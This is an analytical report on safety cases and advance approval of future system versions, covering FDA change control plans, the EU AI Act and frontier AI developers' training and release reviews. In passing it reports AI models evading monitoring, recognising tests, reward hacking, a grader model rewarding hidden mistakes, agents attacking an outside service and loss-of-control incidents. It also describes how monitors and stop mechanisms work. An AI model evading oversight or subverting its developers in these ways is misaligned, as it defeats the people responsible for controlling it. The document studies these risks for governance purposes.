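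In the server example, the record for the monitoring result would include the two-hour limit, and software could block a release with 12-hour tasks. New weights would have a different hash, so the old results would no longer automatically apply to them. Zhao built a prototype for a system that answers questions from documents, and the prototype blocked versions that did not meet the safety policy.

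Lee and colleagues propose three connected programs. Developers would use the first to build and update the safety case, and regulators or outside assessors would use the second to check it. The third would be a registry of approved versions, so auditors could trace changes.

These tools could make the second and third steps of a conformity check much faster. But a program that confirms that a score is above 0.95 cannot determine whether 0.95 is enough or whether the test measured the right thing. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no access to the weights, so they cannot calculate the weights' hash and depend on the supplier to report a change.

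### Problems that belong to no module

Zhao also proposes rules for combining results, and one of the examples shows how this can go wrong. Two models vote on an answer. One resists 80 per cent of attacks and the other 60 per cent, and Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score as a cautious estimate. But if fooling either model is enough to spoil the vote, and no attack fools both, the pair resists only 40 per cent. Both original scores are correct, and the error is in the assumption about how the models interact.

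Testers can miss interactions when they replace part of the system with something simpler. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents with simulated conversations before release. The tests run quickly and have caught faulty tool calls. To avoid altering real accounts, the bank replaces any tool that could make changes with a program that returns a plausible response. As a result, the tests don't cover the real tools' side effects or anything that persists from one conversation to the next.

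The server company could have a similar problem if two agents work on the same machine. One frees up disk space by deleting old backups, which is safe as long as the latest update works. The other installs an update and relies on the old backups in case the update fails. Each agent could pass all its own tests, and the customer could still lose data.

The developer should list everything the modules share, such as files, accounts, memory and computing time, and devote a separate part of the safety case to what could go wrong with these shared resources. It also needs to test the complete system in a copy of the customer's environment, with the real tools connected and several agents running at once.

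How much work the modules save depends on what has changed. A new spending limit may affect only one or two of them, whereas retraining the model may require reassessing most of the safety case.

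## Which later changes do regulators approve in advance?

In the United States, a company that makes medical AI software can seek approval for certain future changes when it applies for approval of the software itself. It describes the changes, and the tests each new version must pass, in a predetermined change control plan. If it follows the plan, it can release the new version without applying again.

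The EU AI Act exempts some planned changes to high-risk AI systems from a second assessment. The EU's code of practice drops certain duties for the most advanced general-purpose models if they are no more dangerous than a model that has already been fully assessed. Both rules start from an existing system, but they let its assessment count for a later version that had not yet been built.

### What goes into a change control plan

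The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers could improve whenever they collect more data. The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

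The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It keeps the three parts described in the December 2024 edition, which is the source of the details and examples here. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August edition also includes example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application.

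The plan begins by describing each change the manufacturer intends to make and how it would affect the device's performance. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will apply the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

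The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

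In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device with versions that each contain one change. It then considers how one change would affect another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

A plan can even leave part of the model's architecture open. For example, if retraining might change the number of layers, the protocol should justify this. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for new uses or for replacing the model without restriction.

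### A patient monitor, before and after approval

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires the retrained model to have a significantly lower false alarm rate than the original, and a sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) within a fixed margin of the original's.

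The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original device detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new model detects at least 88 per cent. In testing, the retrained model detects 89.5 per cent. Whether it passes depends on the number of episodes in the test. The standard error of a measured proportion *p* from *n* independent episodes is:

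√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the same measured sensitivity, the 95 per cent confidence interval starts at about 88.2 per cent with 2,000 episodes, which is high enough for the model to pass. With 500 episodes, it starts at about 86.8 per cent, which is too low for the model to pass.

If the model passes and false alarms have fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users about the change, and documents it in its quality system. It doesn't send the FDA a new application.

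The comparison with the original device is important because small losses add up. If each version's sensitivity only had to be within 2 percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could reduce it from 90 to 80 per cent without breaking the rule. Accumulated changes of this kind also led the FAA to tighten its rule on modified aircraft.

In the FDA's other scenario for this device, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, which requires a new authorisation because the plan did not mention prediction and contained no method for testing it.

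The manufacturer had not been trying to produce this ability and discovered it only after training. In this example, the device falls outside the plan because the manufacturer wants to advertise the ability. The FDA does not discuss a manufacturer that releases the same model without mentioning the ability. Such a release might do little harm in a hospital, where staff use the monitor for the purpose on its label. But users of a general-purpose model will find its unadvertised abilities themselves, so a plan for such a model would need to cover what the model can do as well as what its developer claims.

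### Phones nobody has named

Another example comes closer to a design envelope. A manufacturer has approval for software that analyses photographs of skin lesions taken with one camera, and wants it to run on smartphones and tablets too. The plan sets minimum specifications for the camera and a minimum performance for the software. The manufacturer can add any phone or tablet that meets both requirements, including one that did not exist when the FDA authorised the plan.

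The plan would not cover a heat-sensing camera. It also would not cover a version for patients to use without a doctor, because that would bring risks the manufacturer had not considered. The FDA could accept phones that the plan does not name because the plan limits image quality, which is the property that matters, and requires the manufacturer to test the software on each phone.

The FDA also expects the manufacturer to follow the method it proposed. In a third example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer does so, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer will need a new authorisation, even though the plan covered the retraining itself.

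A manufacturer that wants to widen its plan generally has to submit another application. OPG had more freedom at Darlington, where it revised its envelope after choosing the reactor.

### How common are these plans?

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. These figures cover only one year of authorisations, and *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the total number of authorised AI devices at over 1,247 by mid-2025.

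We can't judge the plans' quality from their number. One manufacturer has updated Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease of unknown cause, under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update: the new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the new version had to do no worse than the old one, within a set margin, in subgroups of patients. These conditions are sensible, but a single update doesn't show what the typical plan is like.

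Outsiders may struggle to judge a plan from public documents. Fewer than half of the 168 device summaries reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and 15.5 per cent reported race or ethnicity. A reader who doesn't know which patients the first model was tested on can't tell whether a retrained model's test covers the same groups.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August 2026 an international forum of medical device regulators finalised principles for adopting them, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

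### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Many of the EU AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. If somebody later makes a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment.

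Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain there how it will keep the system compliant as it changes.

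The Act's definition of a substantial modification appears to extend advance approval to systems that do not learn on their own. A change is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it also affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Planned retraining by engineers should therefore qualify for advance approval.

Suppose a provider plans to retrain its recruitment software every three months. It documents that each version must agree with experienced recruiters on at least 85 per cent of test applications, and that agreement rates for men and women may differ by at most 3 percentage points. A version with 87 per cent agreement and a difference of 2 points would be within the plan. If the provider began selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss, that would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment.

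None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act so that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and guidance, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Because the rules do not apply yet, providers have no enforcement decisions from which to learn how precisely they must describe a change, or whether a range of acceptable results is enough.

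The Article differs from the FDA's scheme in who reviews the plan. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can determine the changes in advance without a regulator's approval.

### A model no more dangerous than an earlier one

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and a company can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that it meets them. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, it therefore applies to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

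A company that has signed the code sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model will normally have passed the code's full risk assessment and been reported to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, as it would if it had developed that model itself, and must have no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

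The company can then treat the new model as similarly safe or safer, for a particular kind of risk, if:

1. it does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
2. the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk; and
3. it knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

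It also has to leave a margin for uncertainty, such as errors in measurement.

Suppose a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model. The original scores 46 per cent on a test of hacking ability and the small version scores 40, and the company foresees no new kind of attack. If both models have the same safeguards, the small one probably qualifies with respect to the risk of cyberattack. If the company releases the small model without the monitoring to save money, the lower score is no longer enough, because the lack of monitoring is a known difference that could increase the risk.

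The condition on tendencies could exclude a model with ordinary benchmark results. For example, it would be hard to call GPT-6.2 Astra similarly safe on loss of control, because it was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring.

For a model that qualifies, the company does not have to bring in independent external evaluators. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The company still has to identify the risks itself and run the benchmarks to show that the conditions hold.

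### When the company must update its report

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies the reporting rules by updating a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The cause could be further training that changes the model's capabilities, a connection to other OpenAI products that increases risk, or a serious incident. Under the code, a company that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

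For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

These rules determine when a company must reassess a model. The AI Office does not approve future versions in advance. The company also documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted something similar, and it could be useful for a system whose design is not yet final. A developer might write that its argument fails if the model can run for more than two hours or write to its own memory.

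### A change, a procedure or a comparison

| Rule | What it bounds | What the new version has to match | Who decides whether it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | Particular changes, and the procedure for making and testing them | Pass marks in the plan, with tests against the original and latest versions | The manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised |
| Article 43(4) | Particular changes to the system and its performance | The description in the technical documentation | The provider |
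| Code of practice | The new model's risk relative to an earlier model's | The reference model | The developer |

Limits on particular changes work best when the developer knows what it will want to alter. The manufacturer of the skin software knew it would need to support more phones. An AI company planning its next training run may not know which methods it will use, so a short list of permitted changes would soon be out of date.

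Without a list of permitted changes, a company could still change the architecture, data and training method and show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. But most developers train each new flagship model to be more capable than the last, so it will usually fail this test for risks that grow with capability. The comparison is more useful for smaller models and minor updates than for the decisions that carry the most risk.

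Equal benchmark scores are also limited evidence that two models are equally capable. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, and two models with the same lower bound may have quite different upper limits.

A procedure is the easiest thing to specify before the design is settled, but on its own it guarantees little about the result. This was the main objection to the NRC's design acceptance criteria for digital controls. The FDA partly avoids this problem by also requiring pass marks. Similarly, a developer choosing between two AI architectures could fix the tests and pass marks now and apply them to whichever model it trains.

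### Does the developer mark its own work?

In all three cases the developer usually decides whether its new version fits the terms. The developer has a commercial interest in finding that the version fits, since the alternative is delay and expense. Boeing had a similar interest when it assessed MCAS.

The FDA's scheme leaves some room for judgement that a manufacturer could abuse. After a failed test, the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A company under pressure could reach that conclusion too readily. It could also retrain the model repeatedly until one version passes. If an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company tries ten such versions on independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require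 the company to report all of them.

A mistake may also go unnoticed for a long time. The manufacturer summarises its changes in its next application to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to re-examine whether changes that followed the plan were adequate.

The best reply is that manufacturers already judge their own changes. Without a plan, a manufacturer has to decide whether a change is significant enough to need an application. A plan gives it less freedom, at least for the changes the plan covers, because it must judge them against criteria that it set before it knew the results and that the FDA has seen.

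Selling a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can ask a court for an injunction or have the devices seized. The manufacturer must keep records of each change, and the FDA may require it to report when a device does not work as intended under the plan. For devices that need full premarket approval, the FDA must reject a plan if the manufacturer's production methods do not meet its quality rules. These rules deter a company that expects someone to check its records, but they don't protect patients who use a faulty version before anyone checks those records.

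In the United States, many new devices win clearance by comparison with an earlier device, which can be one that the company has updated under its plan. The law requires the comparison to be with the earlier device as it was before those updates, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated version in a new application. This prevents an update that only the manufacturer has checked from becoming the standard for the next product.

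These replies are weaker for the EU rules. Under Article 43(4), the authorities can demand the provider's documentation, but for most high-risk uses nobody outside the company will have reviewed the planned changes before they take effect. Under the code of practice, a company that finds its own model similarly safe no longer needs outside evaluators, who would be best placed to dispute that finding. Before the exemption applies, an evaluator could check only the comparison at little cost, by rerunning the benchmarks on both models and looking for differences the company has overlooked.

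## What do frontier AI developers assess before training and release?

Since August 2026, OpenAI has asked for more evidence of safety before its largest training runs. It now reviews each model separately for research, for use by its own staff and for release to customers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks. All three companies mostly approve one step at a time, using the evidence they have at that point. A developer with a design envelope would commit to limits before it had that evidence.

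### The run that OpenAI held back

Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face a month before. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still delaying its largest planned run until it had more evidence from smaller ones.

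OpenAI did not say in that post how much evidence would be enough. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the results met a standard set in advance or one the company chose after seeing them.

Small runs are also better evidence for some claims than for others. If the large run will use the same software, a developer can use a small run to check whether every command from a model in training passes through the monitoring system. A small run is much weaker evidence that the monitoring system would detect a larger model's attempts to evade it, because the larger model may be better at hiding them.

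### What goes into a training safety case

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September on safety cases for reinforcement learning have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

The technical part covers training the model, isolating it from outside systems, and monitoring what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should check the training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task instead of doing it. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that would block the model.

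The operational part covers approvals, dissent, accountability, pauses and the risk that remains after all safeguards. Under the guidelines, developers should find the root cause of incidents and, according to thezvi's summary, disclose what happened afterwards.

Developers should also be able to trace everything they used a model for if it turns out to be misaligned, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This matters because companies use some models to write training data for other models or to grade their answers. Suppose model A graded model B's answers during B's training, and staff later discover that A gave high marks to answers that hid mistakes. The company would have to reopen B's safety case even though nobody had changed B.

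OpenAI calls safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power "an aspirational north star" and does not claim that it can write them yet. It expects the guidelines to change, and says one difficulty is that AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. By November it nevertheless counted safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

The guidelines partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a model. But they cover only reinforcement learning, which usually starts after the developer has chosen the architecture and finished pre-training. A safety case written at this point comes too late to inform the choice of architecture, but before the later training, the final weights and the deployment stack are fixed.

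### Who can stop a run?

OpenAI recommends that several senior leaders review the safety case and that each be able to veto the run. These would include the head or vice-president of the relevant research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It also recommends that the leaders responsible for the run be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident. IT之家 reports that this should count in their performance reviews.

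An individual veto gives the head of safety more power than the Preparedness Framework does. Under that framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

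More vetoes help only if the people who hold them notice different things. If each of three leaders had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. If they all relied on the same summary and it omitted the flaw, three vetoes would be no better than one.

The guidelines therefore also recommend inviting dissent through pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain what went wrong. As with defeaters, later reviewers need to see the reply to each objection, who accepted the remaining risk, and what would reopen the question. For example, an engineer might object that nobody has tested the monitoring on runs longer than a week. If the company accepts this risk because the planned run will last five days, extending the run to ten days should automatically reopen the objection.

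People also have to feel free to object. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in 2026, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they used to be able to disagree openly and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during work with an outside safety group. Accounts of the dismissals differ, but if staff are afraid to speak, a lack of recorded objections to a safety case is poor evidence that nobody has any.

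### When a run must stop

In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams. The teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The September guidelines go further and recommend that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

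By November OpenAI had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Most of the delay therefore probably comes before the order. If 1,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds and 360,000 in an hour, which is how long the August procedure could take if both half-hours ran out. The Control Room is an improvement, but it would not save much time unless people or software also decided faster.

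These rules stop a run when something looks wrong, but a run can depart from its safety case without triggering them. For instance, the engineers might add a new kind of task halfway through, and the model might behave well on it at first. If the safety case relied on the model never seeing such tasks, it no longer describes the run. With an envelope, the new task would itself be a reason to pause. OpenAI's recommended thresholds for test recognition come closest to an envelope, because the developer sets them in advance and can compare each version of the model with them.

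### Separate reviews for three stages

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI describes what a model may access at each of the three stages. During research, the company trains and tests it in isolation, without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work and can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. External deployment makes it available to other people and organisations. The review before each step covers both the model and its safeguards.

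As the model gains wider access, the company's main argument for its safety relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A result such as "the model failed to reach the internet in 10,000 attempts" may be good evidence during research, but it is irrelevant once employees give the model a web browser. The company has to gather evidence for the later argument while the earlier one still holds.

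It is less clear who must see the results. OpenAI says its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so some might not be. The legal framework it published in May gives less protection at the early stages, because it covers released models and only those internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute agrees that risks now emerge earlier and says that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, especially during development. The institute plans to help companies develop better practices but does not intend to impose requirements.

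### How much damage may training do to other people?

Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI wrongly assumes that reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should train models this way only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that any difficulty in guaranteeing this is the company's problem.

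Thezvi replies that some expected damage is acceptable if OpenAI can easily pay for all of it and does, but that damage with no upper limit would be different. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

No safety case can offer the absolute guarantee Heelan asks for, but he is right that a company should settle what it may do to outsiders before it decides to train. Thezvi's condition also requires an upper bound on the damage. A record of past incidents does not provide one, because a company that has paid for 80 small incidents has learned little about how bad the next could be.

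David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework before leaving OpenAI, has a wider complaint about the company's culture. He thinks AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection and slow, careful planning, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. In his view, it is no longer good enough to release systems and strengthen the safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both by then, although it paused training only after incidents.

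### What the outside assessors may see and publish

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. ITPro links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. Most of the terms below come from documents that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

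| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run; a wider study of monitoring is not yet settled |
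| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; sees safety case documents; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. This resembles the structure of a safety case. But the evidence will come from existing models and training records, so OpenAI would need a further argument to apply the findings to its next model.

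OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

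OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Thezvi thinks the agreements fall well short of that because they are brief, limit whom the assessors may talk to and give them no access to Slack. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed employees, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondering why they had to. OpenAI says it worked out the procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase.

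Thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for a system whose configuration is fixed only after assessment, because someone has to confirm that OpenAI carried out the training run its safety case described. An outsider with access to the training records could do that without judging the harder scientific questions.

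### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Anthropic's original policy was closer to an envelope than its current policy is. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In principle, one set of safeguards could cover any model below the next threshold, whatever its architecture or training.

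This envelope had essentially one parameter, capability, which leaves out how a model tends to behave. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did include a margin. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording leaves the size of the margin to judgement.

Anthropic replaced this approach on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. The danger, which the English court identified in the first Rochdale case, is that an assessment offers little protection if the developer need not stay within what it assessed.

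The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July and relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports. The first Risk Report is more than 100 pages long and evaluates the catastrophic risks posed by Anthropic's AI systems, given what the company knows about their capabilities and its own safeguards. Assessing the systems together is sensible because their combined risk can be too high even when each model looks acceptable. But a report that starts from known capabilities mainly covers existing models and does not set limits for the candidates that might come next.

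Outside review has become stronger since February. Under a change made in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to pick a sympathetic reviewer.

Anthropic has also delayed work at an earlier stage than OpenAI's guidelines cover. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it postponed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. More of the configuration is undecided before pre-training than at later stages, so a safety argument made at that point could still influence the design.

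Anthropic argued in a November research paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model could refuse a dangerous request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times. Any margin below a threshold would also have to allow for this.

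### How large should Google DeepMind's margin be?

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that concern it. These thresholds extend to unfinished models, because the company assumes that a safe result for one model will cover those it develops before the next round of tests. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's rule that appropriate internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, must then review and approve the plan.

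Whether the assumption is safe depends on the size of the gap, the speed of progress and the time between tests. Suppose the company tests every three months, its models improve by at most 4 points a month on a test of hacking, and the test can be wrong by up to 3 points. The alert threshold then has to be at least 15 points below the dangerous level (3 × 4 + 3). If it were only 10 points below, the company could go from a model just under the alert threshold to a dangerous one in two and a half months, before the next test, even if the test had no error.

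Testing at fixed intervals is risky because progress may accelerate. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's first framework instead required the tests to be repeated whenever effective training computation (computation adjusted for better methods) doubled. A run that increased it sixteenfold would need four rounds of testing, however quickly the company completed it. But this trigger would miss a model that became more dangerous because it gained a new tool, so a developer would need to combine it with other triggers.

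### Waiting for evidence or committing in advance

Under staged approval, the developer deals with uncertainty by postponing each decision until it has evidence about the actual model. With an envelope, it instead sets the limits first and agrees to stop or reassess if the model does not meet them. The table compares current practice with the four premises of the envelope argument.

| Premise | OpenAI's training cases and reviews | Anthropic's Risk Reports | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds |
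|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters capture everything that matters | A broad list, including behaviour, isolation and monitoring | A few categories of catastrophe, with capabilities and safeguards | Mainly capabilities |
| The envelope contains every candidate | No stated range of candidates | Begins with existing systems | Assumed for models developed before the next tests |
| The risk is tolerable everywhere inside | Judged one stage at a time | Judged for the systems assessed | Assumed below the alert threshold |
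| The final system lies inside | The next review examines the real model, but not against a stated envelope | No stated envelope to check against | Checked at the next tests |

OpenAI does best on the first premise, but it still relies on a long list. Thezvi worries about this reliance on enumeration and doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety research community, raises a more basic difficulty. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which people will use it, but Long argues that for a highly capable AI system these steps run into unsolved scientific questions. For example, if an agent can copy itself or recruit other programs, it is hard to say where the system ends.

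None of the three companies appears to have published a range of candidate configurations with a worst case for each hazard.

A strong argument for staged approval is that it uses evidence about the real model, such as the tests that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Staged approval also suits a developer that does not know enough to set a believable limit at the start.

The weakness of reviewing a training run in stages is that the developer has spent more money by the time of each decision. Suppose a run costs $400 million in four equal stages. Stopping at the first review saves $300 million, but stopping at the last saves only $100 million, and by then the company may be one stage away from a valuable product. A pass mark that the leaders wrote down before the run began would be harder to relax at that point than a general requirement that they be satisfied.

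Small risks can also add up across reviews. If a company accepts an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious incident at each of ten stages, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 per cent, though nobody may have decided that this was acceptable.

The two methods overlap and are easy to combine. When reviewers allow a run to continue for another month, they are already judging a model that does not exist yet, because training will change the model during that month. They could record that judgement as a small envelope. It might permit only listed kinds of task, cap the additional computation, and require a pause if the model exceeded its authority in more than one task in 1,000. At the next review, they would check the model against these limits and set new ones for the following month.

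OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits would work somewhat similarly, on a larger scale. Besides limits based on perplexity and other tests, Altman and Brockman want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. According to InfoCom, they leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could at least agree on how to measure the levels.
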